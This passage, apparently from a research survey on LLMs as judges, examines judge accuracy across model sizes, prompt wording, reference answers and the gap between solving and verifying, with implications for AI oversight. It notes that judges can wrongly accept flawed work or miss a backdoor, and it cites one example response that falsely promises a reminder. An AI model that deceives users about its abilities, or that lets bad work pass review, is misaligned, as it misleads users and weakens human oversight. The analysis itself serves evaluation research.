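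However, a more detailed prompt does not always help a small model. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues had judges compare descriptions of oil and gas drilling operations with reference sentences. One prompt listed eight weighted criteria, with the most weight on whether the main operation matched. This prompt helped larger models, but smaller ones misapplied the weights, and the longer instructions amplified their errors. Benzine and colleagues conclude that only models with 70B parameters or more track the field's constraints effectively.

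That finding conflicts less with the Kev result than it seems to. With the Kev checklist, the model answers each question separately and a program averages the answers, whereas the drilling prompt requires the model to apply eight weighted criteria at once. Benzine and colleagues themselves recommend moving the arithmetic out of the model. The size a judge needs to be may depend on how much of the procedure the developer leaves to it.

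### Stability when the instructions change

A judge can also be unreliable even if it is wrong no more often than other judges. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when its instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. For example, one version of a factuality prompt asks whether a statement is factually correct, and another asks whether it is accurate. The study tested 25 judges on 880 items, divided among factuality, the coherence of summaries, the relevance of passages and preferences between responses.

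Some judges give different verdicts even when the prompt is identical. The researchers therefore ran each prompt twice and subtracted:

cost of rewording = agreement across two wordings − agreement across two runs of one wording

A negative number means that rewording changes more verdicts than asking again in the same words. The measure does not depend on whether the verdicts are right, so a judge that makes the same mistakes under both wordings counts as perfectly stable.

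Three models from the Qwen3 family, all from one generation and run under the same limits, allow a comparison by size. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that size did not consistently order the cost of rewording on any of the four tasks. On relevance, the 14B model lost 0.4 points of agreement while the 8B and 32B models lost 3.2 and 3.6. But the numbers behind the subtraction have a clearer pattern. Here are two of the tasks:

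| Model | Factuality: same wording | Factuality: reworded | Cost | Coherence: same wording | Coherence: reworded | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 85.2% | −6.0 | 72.8% | 56.0% | −16.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.0% | 88.8% | −4.2 | 78.0% | 57.6% | −20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.6% | 95.2% | −4.4 | 97.6% | 70.4% | −27.2 |

Agreement across wordings rises with model size on all four tasks. The drop in agreement caused by rewording doesn't shrink correspondingly, because larger models are also more consistent when the wording stays the same and so have more agreement to lose. On coherence, the 32B model has the highest agreement in both conditions and the largest drop.

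Because of this effect, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret any result where a judge's agreement with itself is below 90%, which excludes the two smaller models' coherence figures. The subtraction is the right way to measure how much the wording itself contributes, but someone who will run the judge once, with one prompt, might care more about the raw figure. By that measure, the largest Qwen3 model is the most dependable.

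### Three ways to read a threshold off a curve

The simplest rule, human parity, sets the threshold at the size where a judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Another rule sets it at the bend, the size after which extra parameters bring much smaller gains. A third rule, the crossover, sets it at the size where a model becomes better at judging answers than at producing them.

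Human parity and the bend give different thresholds on the data from Han and colleagues. In this table, the bend is the model size after which the gain in kappa per doubling in size falls most.

| Family | Kappa above 0.801 | Inside the top tier | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Never | 70B | 3B |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 27B | None |
| Qwen2.5 | Never | 32B | 32B |

In the Llama family, agreement rises more slowly with model size after 3B. The curve bends there because the 1B model was useless as a judge, which made a large improvement easy. Kappa at 3B was still only 0.626, far below the experts' 0.801, so a developer can't use the bend to decide whether a judge is good enough. The Gemma family has no such bend, since its gains per doubling of model size were larger from 12B to 27B than from 1B to 12B.

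The 70B Llama missed human parity by 0.003, which is too small a gap to be meaningful with about 2,000 items, but the threshold puts it in the same class as a model that missed by 0.1. The threshold would also change with a different set of experts. If they were less consistent, smaller judges would reach parity without any change in how they judge.

On the ladder from Cao and colleagues, the bend could plausibly be placed at 2B or 27B. Gains slow most sharply at 2B, from about 8.6 points per doubling in size below it to 4.5 points just above it, but accuracy keeps rising until 27B. The Kev ladder bends at 4B, but it has only three models, so a bend could not have appeared at any other size.

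The crossover rule comes closest to the verification asymmetry, since it tests whether evaluation is easier than generation for the same model. It is also the easiest to misapply, because a model that guesses will be right half the time when choosing between two answers but almost never when solving a difficult maths problem. A very weak model that judges at 50% and solves at 2% would therefore pass the test by guessing.

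A fairer comparison converts solving into judging. Suppose a model can solve a share s of the questions and has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. It could work out its own answer and pick the candidate that matches. Suppose further that when it gets the question wrong, its answer matches neither candidate and it guesses. Its accuracy as a judge would be:

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

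A model that solves 40% of the questions could reach 70% accuracy as a judge by solving each question and comparing its answer with the candidates. If it actually scores 65% as a judge, its judging score exceeds its solving score but is lower than it would get by solving and comparing. Solving and comparing is less accurate when the model's own mistakes tend to match the wrong candidate. If they always do, the accuracy is only s, the share of questions the model solves.

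The size comparisons above don't include how well the judges solve the questions themselves, so they can't locate this crossover. One result hints at where it might lie. Kev-4B scored 66.6% on JudgeBench unaided and 88.0% when it could check each response against an answer written by GPT-5.6, a much stronger OpenAI model. For this judge and these questions, evaluation seems to have been hard largely because it involved finding the answer. The crossover will shift with the difficulty of the items, as the other two thresholds do.

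Even a well-measured threshold would rise as the models being judged improve. Bai and colleagues wrote that AI supervision can keep up with stronger systems only if the supervisor remains aligned and its capability grows in proportion to theirs. A 27B judge that is adequate for the answers in today's test set might be inadequate for the next model's answers. Using human parity as the standard can hide this, because harder answers can also reduce agreement among the human raters. If their agreement with each other falls as far as the judge's agreement with them, the judge still counts as having reached parity.

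### Smooth progress and sharp scores

A threshold may appear only because of how researchers score the models. In response to claims that abilities appear suddenly in larger language models, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that an all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look like a jump.

Consider a judge that has to check a ten-step argument and counts as successful only if it judges every step correctly. If its errors on different steps are independent, its success rate is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

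| Accuracy per step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column shows the judge improving in small steps, from which a reader could predict the right-hand column. A reader who saw only the right-hand column might think that the judge acquired a new ability somewhere between 90% and 99%.

Pass marks do the same thing more crudely. The Llama judges at 3B, 8B and 70B have kappas of 0.626, 0.730 and 0.798, so agreement rises with size, but by less at each step. The top-tier rule fails the two smaller judges and passes the 70B one.

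The best reply is that an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. If one missed backdoor ruins a code review, a judge that catches nine out of ten is less than nine tenths as useful as one that catches them all. Usefulness can then have a real threshold even though the underlying ability grew smoothly, and the threshold claim requires no more than that. But the location of the threshold then depends on the task and on how much error its users can tolerate, and a plot of average agreement against model size shows neither.

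Some sharp changes also appear under more than one metric. Between the 1B and 3B Llama models, kappa rises from 0.005 to 0.626 and the correlation with the experts' scores from 0.02 to 0.731. Neither measure is all-or-nothing, so the scoring can't easily explain such large increases. But they don't show a size threshold, because Gemma 3 at 1B had a kappa of 0.560 and a correlation of 0.614 on the same items. Perhaps the 1B Llama failed at something more basic, such as following the scoring instructions.

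### Training, release date and reasoning

Models of the same size can differ by more than a model family gains from a large increase in size. In the data from Cao and colleagues, three 27B models scored 67.2% (Gemma 3), 70.8% (Qwen3.5) and 71.6% (Qwen3.6). This 4.4-point range is about what the Qwen3.5 family gained between 9B and 27B. Subramanian tested three 27B decision models from different developers, and their accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 73.7%, 76.3% and 87.0%.

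Comparing a model with the base model it was trained from isolates the effect of training more cleanly, because the two are the same size. Kev-4B started as Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which had learned to predict text but had no further training for making decisions. Subramanian ran that base model on the same tasks. In the direct format, Kev's training raised accuracy on LLMBar by about 22 points. Its direct choices on RewardBench 2 were no better than the base model's, with 57.3% accuracy against 60.7%.

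Cao and colleagues fine-tuned four judges on about 35,000 reference labels, separately for each dataset, and tested them on the same pairs as judges that were only prompted. The prompted 2.8T Kimi K3, more than fifty times the size in the 2022 forecast, reached 72.7%. The fine-tuned 4B model was level with it at 72.9%, and the fine-tuned 27B model was three points ahead.

This result suggests that 52B was never a natural boundary, though it doesn't refute Bai and colleagues, who used other items and other models. The size at which prompted models match trained ones depends on how many labels the trained ones get and how closely those labels resemble the test. Fine-tuning also helped unevenly, adding only 1.6 points to Llama-4-Scout, a 109B model. And fine-tuning on each dataset teaches a judge the preferences reflected in that dataset's labels, which may have little to do with quality.

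Release date is an equally poor substitute for capability. Newer models often do better at a given size, as the three 27B models show. But among the 70B Llama models tested by Han and colleagues, kappa fell with each release, from 0.811 for version 3 to 0.798 for 3.1 and 0.786 for 3.3. A version of 3.1 that NVIDIA trained further scored 0.756. The later models may be worse at scoring answers, or they may be stricter than the experts, sometimes correctly. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because the experts' scores are its only standard.

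Reasoning also made a large difference at a fixed size. Subramanian ran Qwen3.5-4B, the general-purpose sibling of Kev-4B, first with an immediate verdict and then with up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning:

| Benchmark | Immediate verdict | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 72.3% | 85.0% |

On JudgeBench, reasoning brought the 4B model level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning, which scored 84.4%. GPT-5.6 rose to 93.1% with reasoning, so a gap between the models remained. The 4B model's reasoning runs used only one presentation order. In 63% of JudgeBench cases, it used up its reasoning allowance before reaching a verdict, and the software forced it to answer. It might have scored higher with a larger allowance.

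But the reasoning judge was much slower. On a shared laptop, it took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, while Kev-4B took 0.7 seconds for a request containing six questions. A developer who reports that judging becomes reliable at 4B or 70B parameters would therefore also have to report how the judge received its questions and how much time it had for reasoning.

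## Easy comparisons, hard comparisons and answers the judge could not produce

A judge's score on a test is an average over easy and hard items, so whoever picks the items helps to set the score. Here are three invented judges that choose between a right answer and a wrong one:

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Test with 80% easy pairs | Test with 20% easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
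| B | 95% | 50% | 86% | 59% |
| C | 98% | 70% | 92% | 76% |

The last two columns are weighted averages. Judge B's average on the mostly easy test is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

Suppose a developer accepts any judge that scores at least 80%. Judges B and C pass the mostly easy test, and no judge passes the mostly hard one. Judge B guesses on every hard pair but still passes any test in which at least two thirds of the pairs are easy, so passing gives the developer no reason to trust it on hard pairs. Judge C passes if at least 36% of the pairs are easy, and judge A passes only if all of them are.

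If A, B and C were three sizes of one model, the mix of easy and hard comparisons would also change where the largest gain appears. On the mostly easy test, the step from A to B adds 12 points and the step from B to C adds 6, which looks like diminishing returns. On the mostly hard test, the same steps add 3 and 17 points, which looks like a sudden gain at the largest size.

### Judging gets easier as the gap widens

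Test sets rarely label items as easy or hard, but the gap in quality between the two things being compared can serve as a substitute. Zheng and colleagues broke down their 2023 MT-Bench results by pair of models. Excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most lopsided pairs. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so lopsided pairs helped raise the average to 85%. The same judge would probably have had a lower average if all six models had been strong.

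Human raters probably agree less with one another on close pairs too, so the judge's errors may not explain all of the drop. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used a gap that doesn't depend on raters. They asked six open models which of two medical licensing exam questions would be harder for candidates, and took the correct answer from real exam results. The models judged 13,520 pairs from the USMLE, the exam for US doctors, and 10,680 from the PANCE, the exam for physician assistants, and saw each pair in both orders.

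The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored about 64% on each exam, with half credit for pairs where its verdict changed when the questions were swapped. Its accuracy exceeded 80% on the pairs with the widest gaps in difficulty. The other models' accuracy also generally rose with the gap, though less smoothly, and Gemma 3 27B stayed close to chance on the PANCE even at moderate gaps. Since these judges compared exam questions rather than answers, the study supports the general pattern but doesn't show how wide a gap in answer quality a judge needs.

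Consistency did not rise with the gap. Gemma 3 27B gave the same verdict in both orders on 82% of PANCE pairs, but it was right on only 54% of those, so a developer who kept only its consistent verdicts would gain very little. Asking for more comparisons didn't help either. Xiong and colleagues combined each judge's verdicts into a ranking of the questions. Gemma 3's PANCE ranking had a correlation of 0.06 with real difficulty after both five and forty comparisons per question. Repetition averages out random errors, but this judge's verdicts contained almost no information about difficulty.

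Wrong answers to plain factual questions are also harder to reject when they are close to the right answer. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a given song held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart, in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. As models improve, more of their mistakes will presumably be near misses of this kind, and so harder for judges to catch.

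### Disagreement among accurate judges

An average can be high even when there is a lot of disagreement on a small group of items. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, combined ten recent models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort to make 60 judges. Each judge was given the correct answers and marked 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test.

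The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the worst reached 92.7%. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 answers, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. The researchers call the remaining 47 answers ambiguous. Two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous answers and on 4.1% of the whole set. A typical pair of such judges therefore disagreed on about 25 answers, and about 17 of those were ambiguous, although ambiguous answers made up only 8% of the test.

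Some of this follows from the definitions. The study defined ambiguous answers as those on which judges disagreed, so disagreement on them had to be high. The researchers settled only these 47 answers by hand and used the judges' majority verdict as the truth for the other 553. If nearly every judge accepted a wrong answer, the study counted those judges as right.

If we take those labels at face value, we can still estimate how the judges did on the ambiguous answers. An accuracy of 96.5% means 21 mistakes per judge. None of them can be on the unanimous answers, and by the definition of the middle group, an average judge makes between 2 and 12 mistakes on that group. The other 9 to 19 must be on the 47 ambiguous answers, so average accuracy on those was between 60% and 82%.

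Judges with similar accuracy also made different kinds of mistakes. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest, although accuracy hardly changed. In the middle group, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct ones. This difference matters for oversight because a wrong rejection leads to a second look, while a wrong acceptance lets bad work through.

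Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar contrast when the ten models rated sentences on a seven-point scale. People agreed more closely about how positive a sentence was (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86) than about how toxic it was (0.68). On sentiment, 3% of the judges were off by more than half a point per sentence, compared with 83% on toxicity. The best model also depended on the prompt and the scale. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve combinations and ninth in two others.

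### How JudgeBench makes hard pairs

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, set out to build a test from hard pairs alone, with correctness labels in place of the preference labels that most earlier tests used. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect hard questions that a program can mark, such as exam questions with a known answer or coding problems with tests.
2. Have one model, GPT-4o, answer each question several times, and mark every answer.
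3. Discard the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. For each of the rest, pair a right answer with a wrong one.
4. Show each pair to the judge twice, with the order swapped the second time. The judge scores if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. Anything else counts as an error.

The resulting 350 pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), maths (56) and coding (42). Both answers in a pair come from the same model, which keeps their style similar, so a judge can't succeed by recognising the better writer. The marking program could count a right answer as wrong if its format was wrong, so Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini re-mark the answers and dropped any on which the two disagreed.

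GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a bare prompt and 56.6% when prompted to work out its own answer first. Tan and colleagues compare these scores with 50% for random guessing, but most kinds of guessing would score lower under the two-order rule. A judge that flips a coin each time will pick the right answer in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and a judge that always picks the first answer will score zero. Only a judge that sticks to its guess after the swap will average 50%.

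Suppose a judge knows the right answer for a share k of the pairs and flips a coin each time for the rest. Then:

score = k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 56.6% would mean that k is 42% and that the judge is right 71% of the time in any single order. GPT-4o may therefore have been further above chance than its score suggests, though it was still a poor judge of these pairs.

The rule also makes one of the more encouraging results harder to interpret. Reward models, which give each response a separate numerical score, did well for their size. One built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while the ordinary 8B model scored 40.9% as a judge. Tan and colleagues infer that a specialised verifier trained from a weak model can judge a stronger one. But swapping the answers can't change a reward model's verdict, so a reward model that guessed would still score 50%. On the coin-flip assumption, the ordinary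 model's 40.9% corresponds to about 61% when the answers are shown in only one order, which would be almost the same as the reward model's score. Four of the five reward models also scored exactly 50% on coding.

### JudgeBench scores since 2024

In a later version of their results, Tan and colleagues report much higher scores for models that reason at length before answering: 73.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 75.4% for o1-preview and 80.9% for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest setting, so the extra reasoning added about ten points.

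By 2026 the benchmark was no longer hard for a strong judge. In Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 reached 93.1% with reasoning. Even the small Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.0%, measured in one presentation order. Under the coin-flip assumption, that would correspond to about 76% by JudgeBench's own rule, still far above GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o's near-chance result is therefore outdated as evidence about current judges.

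How Tan and colleagues chose the pairs helps explain why the scores rose so quickly. Every pair comes from a question that GPT-4o answered correctly only some of the time, so the questions are near the limit of its ability. To measure the effect of this choice, they built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on the pairs from its own answers. GPT-4o's score fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%, which made it the best judge on Claude's pairs.

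A pair that is hard for one judge may therefore be easy for a stronger one. GPT-5.6's score of 93.1% shows that it can catch GPT-4o's mistakes, but gives no direct evidence that it can catch its own or those of a stronger model. An overseer would have to deal with both. Researchers could test whether GPT-5.6 catches its own mistakes by running the same procedure on its answers.

### Whether judging depends on solving

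The procedure rests on a premise: a model that can't reliably solve a problem can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones either. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the questions as well as judge the pairs. The table shows each model's judging score minus its solving score, in percentage points:

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
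| GPT-4o | +2 | +1 | +16 | −14 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1 | +4 | +5 | −24 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +8 | −9 | +2 | −17 | −1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +16 | 0 | +27 | −38 | +7 |

(The paper seems to have swapped Llama's solving scores for reasoning and maths, since only the reverse order gives whole numbers of questions. The table uses that order.)

The overall scores for judging and solving are close for three of the four models, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is highly correlated with the ability to solve. But the totals are close partly because the models score higher at judging than at solving on maths, and lower on coding. With more maths questions and fewer coding ones, the same models would have looked like better judges than solvers. Similar totals also don't show that a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve.

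Still, the judging scores are low given how many questions the models could solve. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions. If its wrong answers matched neither candidate, solving each question and comparing answers would have given it a judging score of 77%, or 66% if it guessed separately each time the candidates were shown in a different order. It scored 56.6%, which is close to what we would expect if its own mistakes nearly always matched the wrong candidate. That is plausible because GPT-4o wrote the wrong candidates, but it can't be the full explanation. Claude and Llama also judged at about the rate at which they solved, and they were judging another model's mistakes. They may make similar mistakes to GPT-4o, or their verdicts may often have changed with the order of the candidates.

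*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) compared LLM judges, question by question, with financial professionals who had marked models' answers as right or wrong. Without a reference answer, a judge agreed well with the experts only on questions it could answer correctly itself. This is stronger support for the premise than matching totals, because it ties each judge's failures to the questions it couldn't solve.

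In coding, the pattern is reversed, and models fail to judge solutions to problems they could often solve. The number of correct answers may be part of the reason. When a question has one right answer, a model that finds it can check any other answer by comparison. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that this shortcut disappears when there are many right answers, and that generating an answer can then be easier than verifying one. Their example is producing two graphs (networks of points and lines) with different structures. Anyone can do this by giving one graph an extra line, but checking whether two arbitrary graphs share a structure can be hard.

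A coding problem also has many correct solutions, so a model can't tell whether a program works just by comparing it with its own correct one. It could run the program, but these judges had only the text. Extensive reasoning seems to make up for much of this disadvantage. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly, so it can't have been better at solving those problems than at judging the pairs.

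Chandak and colleagues also compared the two abilities across model sizes. They tested Qwen models of up to 32B parameters on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Each question came in three forms. In the first, the model picked one option. In the second, it saw each option separately, judged it true or false, and got credit only if it was right about every option. In the third, it answered without seeing any options.

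Picking from the list was far easier than verifying every option or answering without options. Those two tasks were about equally hard, though the smaller models were worse at verification. Even the 32B models answered only about 60% of the questions when they saw no options.

As with the ten-step argument earlier, all-or-nothing marking makes verification look harder than it would on single answers. A looser rule could make it look too easy, because a model that called every option false would be right about nine in ten. The experiment therefore shows that these models couldn't reliably tell the right answer from all the wrong ones unless they could also produce it, but not that judging one answer is always as hard as writing one.

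Picking from a list was much easier, which also matters because a list guarantees that one option is right and may contain clues unrelated to the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4B model to pick answers from the MMLU-Pro options alone, with the question removed, and it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Pairwise tests of judges also guarantee that one option is right, although taking both answers from one model should remove some of the clues. An overseer reviewing a single piece of work has no such guarantee.

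When a judge has no better way to grade an answer than to solve the problem itself, it will often be no more accurate than the model it grades. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many labels such a judge can save.

### What a reference answer changes

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, as in the test by Han and colleagues. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching. They tested it on a 7B model's answers to the hardest MATH problems, where a program can check whether an answer is correct, and used Scott's pi, a chance-corrected statistic much like Cohen's kappa, to measure agreement.

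| Grader | Reference answer | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | No | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | Yes | 0.98 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Yes | 0.97 |

A model with less than 1% of DeepSeek-V3's parameters graded far better with the reference answer than DeepSeek-V3 did without it. An estimate of the model size needed for reliable grading would therefore be very small if judges had reference answers and very large if they did not.

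Chandak and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. No program can mark free-form answers to these, so two of the researchers marked about 800 responses per dataset against the reference answers. Small Qwen3 models with a reference agreed with the two researchers nearly as well as the researchers agreed with each other. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. Krumdick and colleagues likewise found that small models with a reference graded business and finance questions better than larger models without one.

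This may also explain why two studies disagree about reasoning effort. Extra reasoning added ten points to o3-mini's JudgeBench score, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that it made no difference to their judges' accuracy. Their judges had the correct answer, so they had little left to work out. The 96.5% figure therefore measures how well judges match answers to very hard questions against a known correct answer, not how accurately they assess such answers unaided. The two studies used different models and questions, so this explanation remains a guess.

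Reference answers don't solve the problem for oversight, because someone has to know the right answer first. Matching also needs questions with a single right answer. When Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague without their answer options or had several right answers, they lost more than half of the data. They say matching is a poor fit for translation, summaries, theorem proving and coding. It is presumably a poor fit for alignment research too.

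### Where checking is easier

The best evidence that models can judge answers they can't produce comes from tests of factual recall. After their experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues tested commercial models on real ones. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time. When they gave it proposed scores to judge, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average accuracy of 84%.

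GPT 5.4 couldn't have achieved this result just by recalling each score and comparing. It could recall only 50% of the right scores, so even if it rejected every wrong score, its average accuracy across right and wrong scores would be 75%. The model seems to have identified right scores that it could not recall. Each of these figures has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points, so the size of the advantage over recall alone is uncertain.

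The advantage depended on how much had been written about the facts. The models did well at both tasks on recent share prices, which are widely reported. They did much worse on winning lottery numbers, which few pages repeat, and never became reliable at both. The advantage appeared when a model had seen a fact often enough to recognise it but too rarely to recall it. More reasoning did not noticeably improve either ability, which suggests that both depended on whether the model already remembered the fact.

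The two bodies of evidence cover different tasks. Davidson and colleagues studied single facts and deliberately left out questions that take several steps. Most of the questions in JudgeBench and in the tests by Chandak and colleagues require working something out, and on such questions judging ability tracks solving ability much more closely. The maths results are mixed. All four models in the JudgeBench comparison judged pairs of maths solutions better than they solved the problems, but for the Qwen models, verifying every option was about as hard as producing an answer. The format could account for the difference, since identifying the worse of two solutions may take only one visible error.

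Yet even in maths, a model given enough attempts can produce right answers that a verifier fails to pick out. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will produce at least one right answer in ten independent attempts 89% of the time, but a verifier still has to identify it. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measure how often a right answer appears among the attempts but the verifier selects a wrong one. They note that with a perfect verifier, Llama 3.1 8B can match the 70B version on some maths tests, so the small model mainly lacks a good judge there.

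Their remedy is to combine many weak verifiers and give the more accurate ones more weight. They used 33 reward models and LLM judges with 7B to 72B parameters. The researchers assume that only 1% of the questions have labelled answers. They use these labels to estimate how often answers are right, then infer each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Using this method to choose among repeated answers from Llama 3.3 70B gave an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and maths tasks, about level with o3-mini.

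Shared mistakes distort this estimate too, and the method then gives the verifiers that share them more weight.

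## Disagreement about taste and disagreement about correctness

Each JudgeBench pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, so a judge that disagrees with the label has made a mistake. But many pairs that people label have no right answer. In one example from Cao and colleagues, a user asks for the best home workout routine. Response A explains that this depends on weight, fitness and training history, and recommends asking a doctor and a trainer. Response B lists six exercises, including squats and chin-ups. Of 19 LLM judges, 8 preferred A and 11 preferred B. Yet all 19 rated B as more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated A as more insightful.

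The judges apparently detected the same differences but weighed them differently. A judge and a human rater can differ in this way too, so a low agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad at telling responses apart.

### Perception and priorities

Cao and colleagues call these two parts of a verdict perception and prioritization. To separate the two, they had their 21 judges give an overall verdict on 50,013 pairs of responses from their 17 datasets. In separate requests, they also asked each judge which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour, level of detail and factual accuracy, but not which was better.

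The judges answered every attribute question twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time, for a total of 182.7 million requests. An attribute judgment counted only if the judge picked the same response both times. The main comparison excludes the two smallest judges, which picked whichever response came second about 80% of the time.

When two of the remaining 19 judges chose the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons analysed. When they chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9%, which Cao and colleagues call hidden consensus. That figure falls to 83.6% if we include the two smallest judges. Guessing would give 50%.

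The researchers found the same pattern in a study of seven people. On 21 pairs that had divided the judges, the people agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. The researchers chose these pairs, and the two or three attributes they asked about in each, to make the differences easy to inspect. The study therefore shows that hidden consensus can occur among people, but not how common it is.

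It is less clear that people and LLM judges perceive responses alike. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how 151 people and three LLM judges rated the behavior of 25 models on five traits, including caution and verbosity. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.51 on average. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's.

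Much of that last difference could be noise, though. People rated only 300 of the 2,500 responses, and their verbosity ratings had a reliability of 0.31, which limits their correlation with anything else to about √0.31, or 0.56.

### Where the consensus is weakest

The 85.9% figure covers only the comparisons on which both judges answered consistently, which were 22% of all attribute comparisons on pairs where they chose different winners. When Cao and colleagues counted a single answer per question instead, agreement on those pairs fell to 69.5%. Across all pairs, single answers about attributes matched 76.5% of the time, no more often than overall verdicts did (76.7%). Hidden consensus therefore applies to differences clear enough for both judges to identify twice.

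It also varies a great deal by attribute. These figures include all 21 judges:

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Comparisons counted, different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 88.8% | 89.2% | 13.6% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% | 21.6% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% | 9.9% |
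| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 14.8% |

Judges that chose different winners nearly always agreed about which response was longer, but they often disagreed about which one was correct. If two judges disagree about a checkable answer, one of them is wrong, and different priorities can't explain the disagreement. Lower agreement about correctness is also to be expected among these judges, because correctness strongly influences most verdicts and judges that disagree about it tend to choose different winners. Across all the attributes, agreement averaged 87.1% for the quarter with the least influence on verdicts and 76.8% for the quarter with the most.

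The explanation that judges see the same things but value them differently therefore fits style and detail better than correctness. The high figure for hallucination rate is odd, since a response with more invented facts should also be less accurate. Judges may rely on different cues when assessing hallucination and accuracy.

Even full agreement on the attributes of two responses doesn't prove that the choice between them is a matter of taste. In another case shown to people, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. One response admits that it has no sense of time and offers instructions for setting an alarm, and the other promises the reminder. People split 3 to 4 and the judges 10 to 11. Everyone agreed that the first response was more open about its limits and the second more direct. But if the assistant can't send reminders, the promise is false and the user won't be reminded.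 The dataset labels the first response as better.

### Estimating a judge's priorities

To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic model that predicts each judge's overall verdicts from its attribute judgments:

Pr(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if the judge rated A as having more of an attribute, −1 if it rated B as having more, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. Each w is the weight of that attribute in the judge's verdicts, and b is any general lean towards A. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability.

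Suppose the workout example has only two attributes and b is 0. B is more specific, so d is −1 for specificity, and A is more insightful, so d is 1 for insightfulness. A judge who gives specificity a weight of 0.5 and insightfulness a weight of 1 has a total of 0.5 and prefers A with 62% probability. A second judge with the weights reversed has a total of −0.5 and prefers A with 38% probability. The first judge is therefore more likely to choose A and the second more likely to choose B, although they perceive the responses identically.

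The fitted models predicted about 82% of the judges' own verdicts. When the researchers fitted a judge's weights separately on two halves of the data, the two sets of weights nearly matched, with a reliability of at least 0.91. Weights from different judges had an average correlation of 0.61. In a simulation where all the judges had the same true weights, the average correlation was 0.94, so estimation error explains little of the differences between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness, while Gemma-4-31B put instruction-following above correctness.

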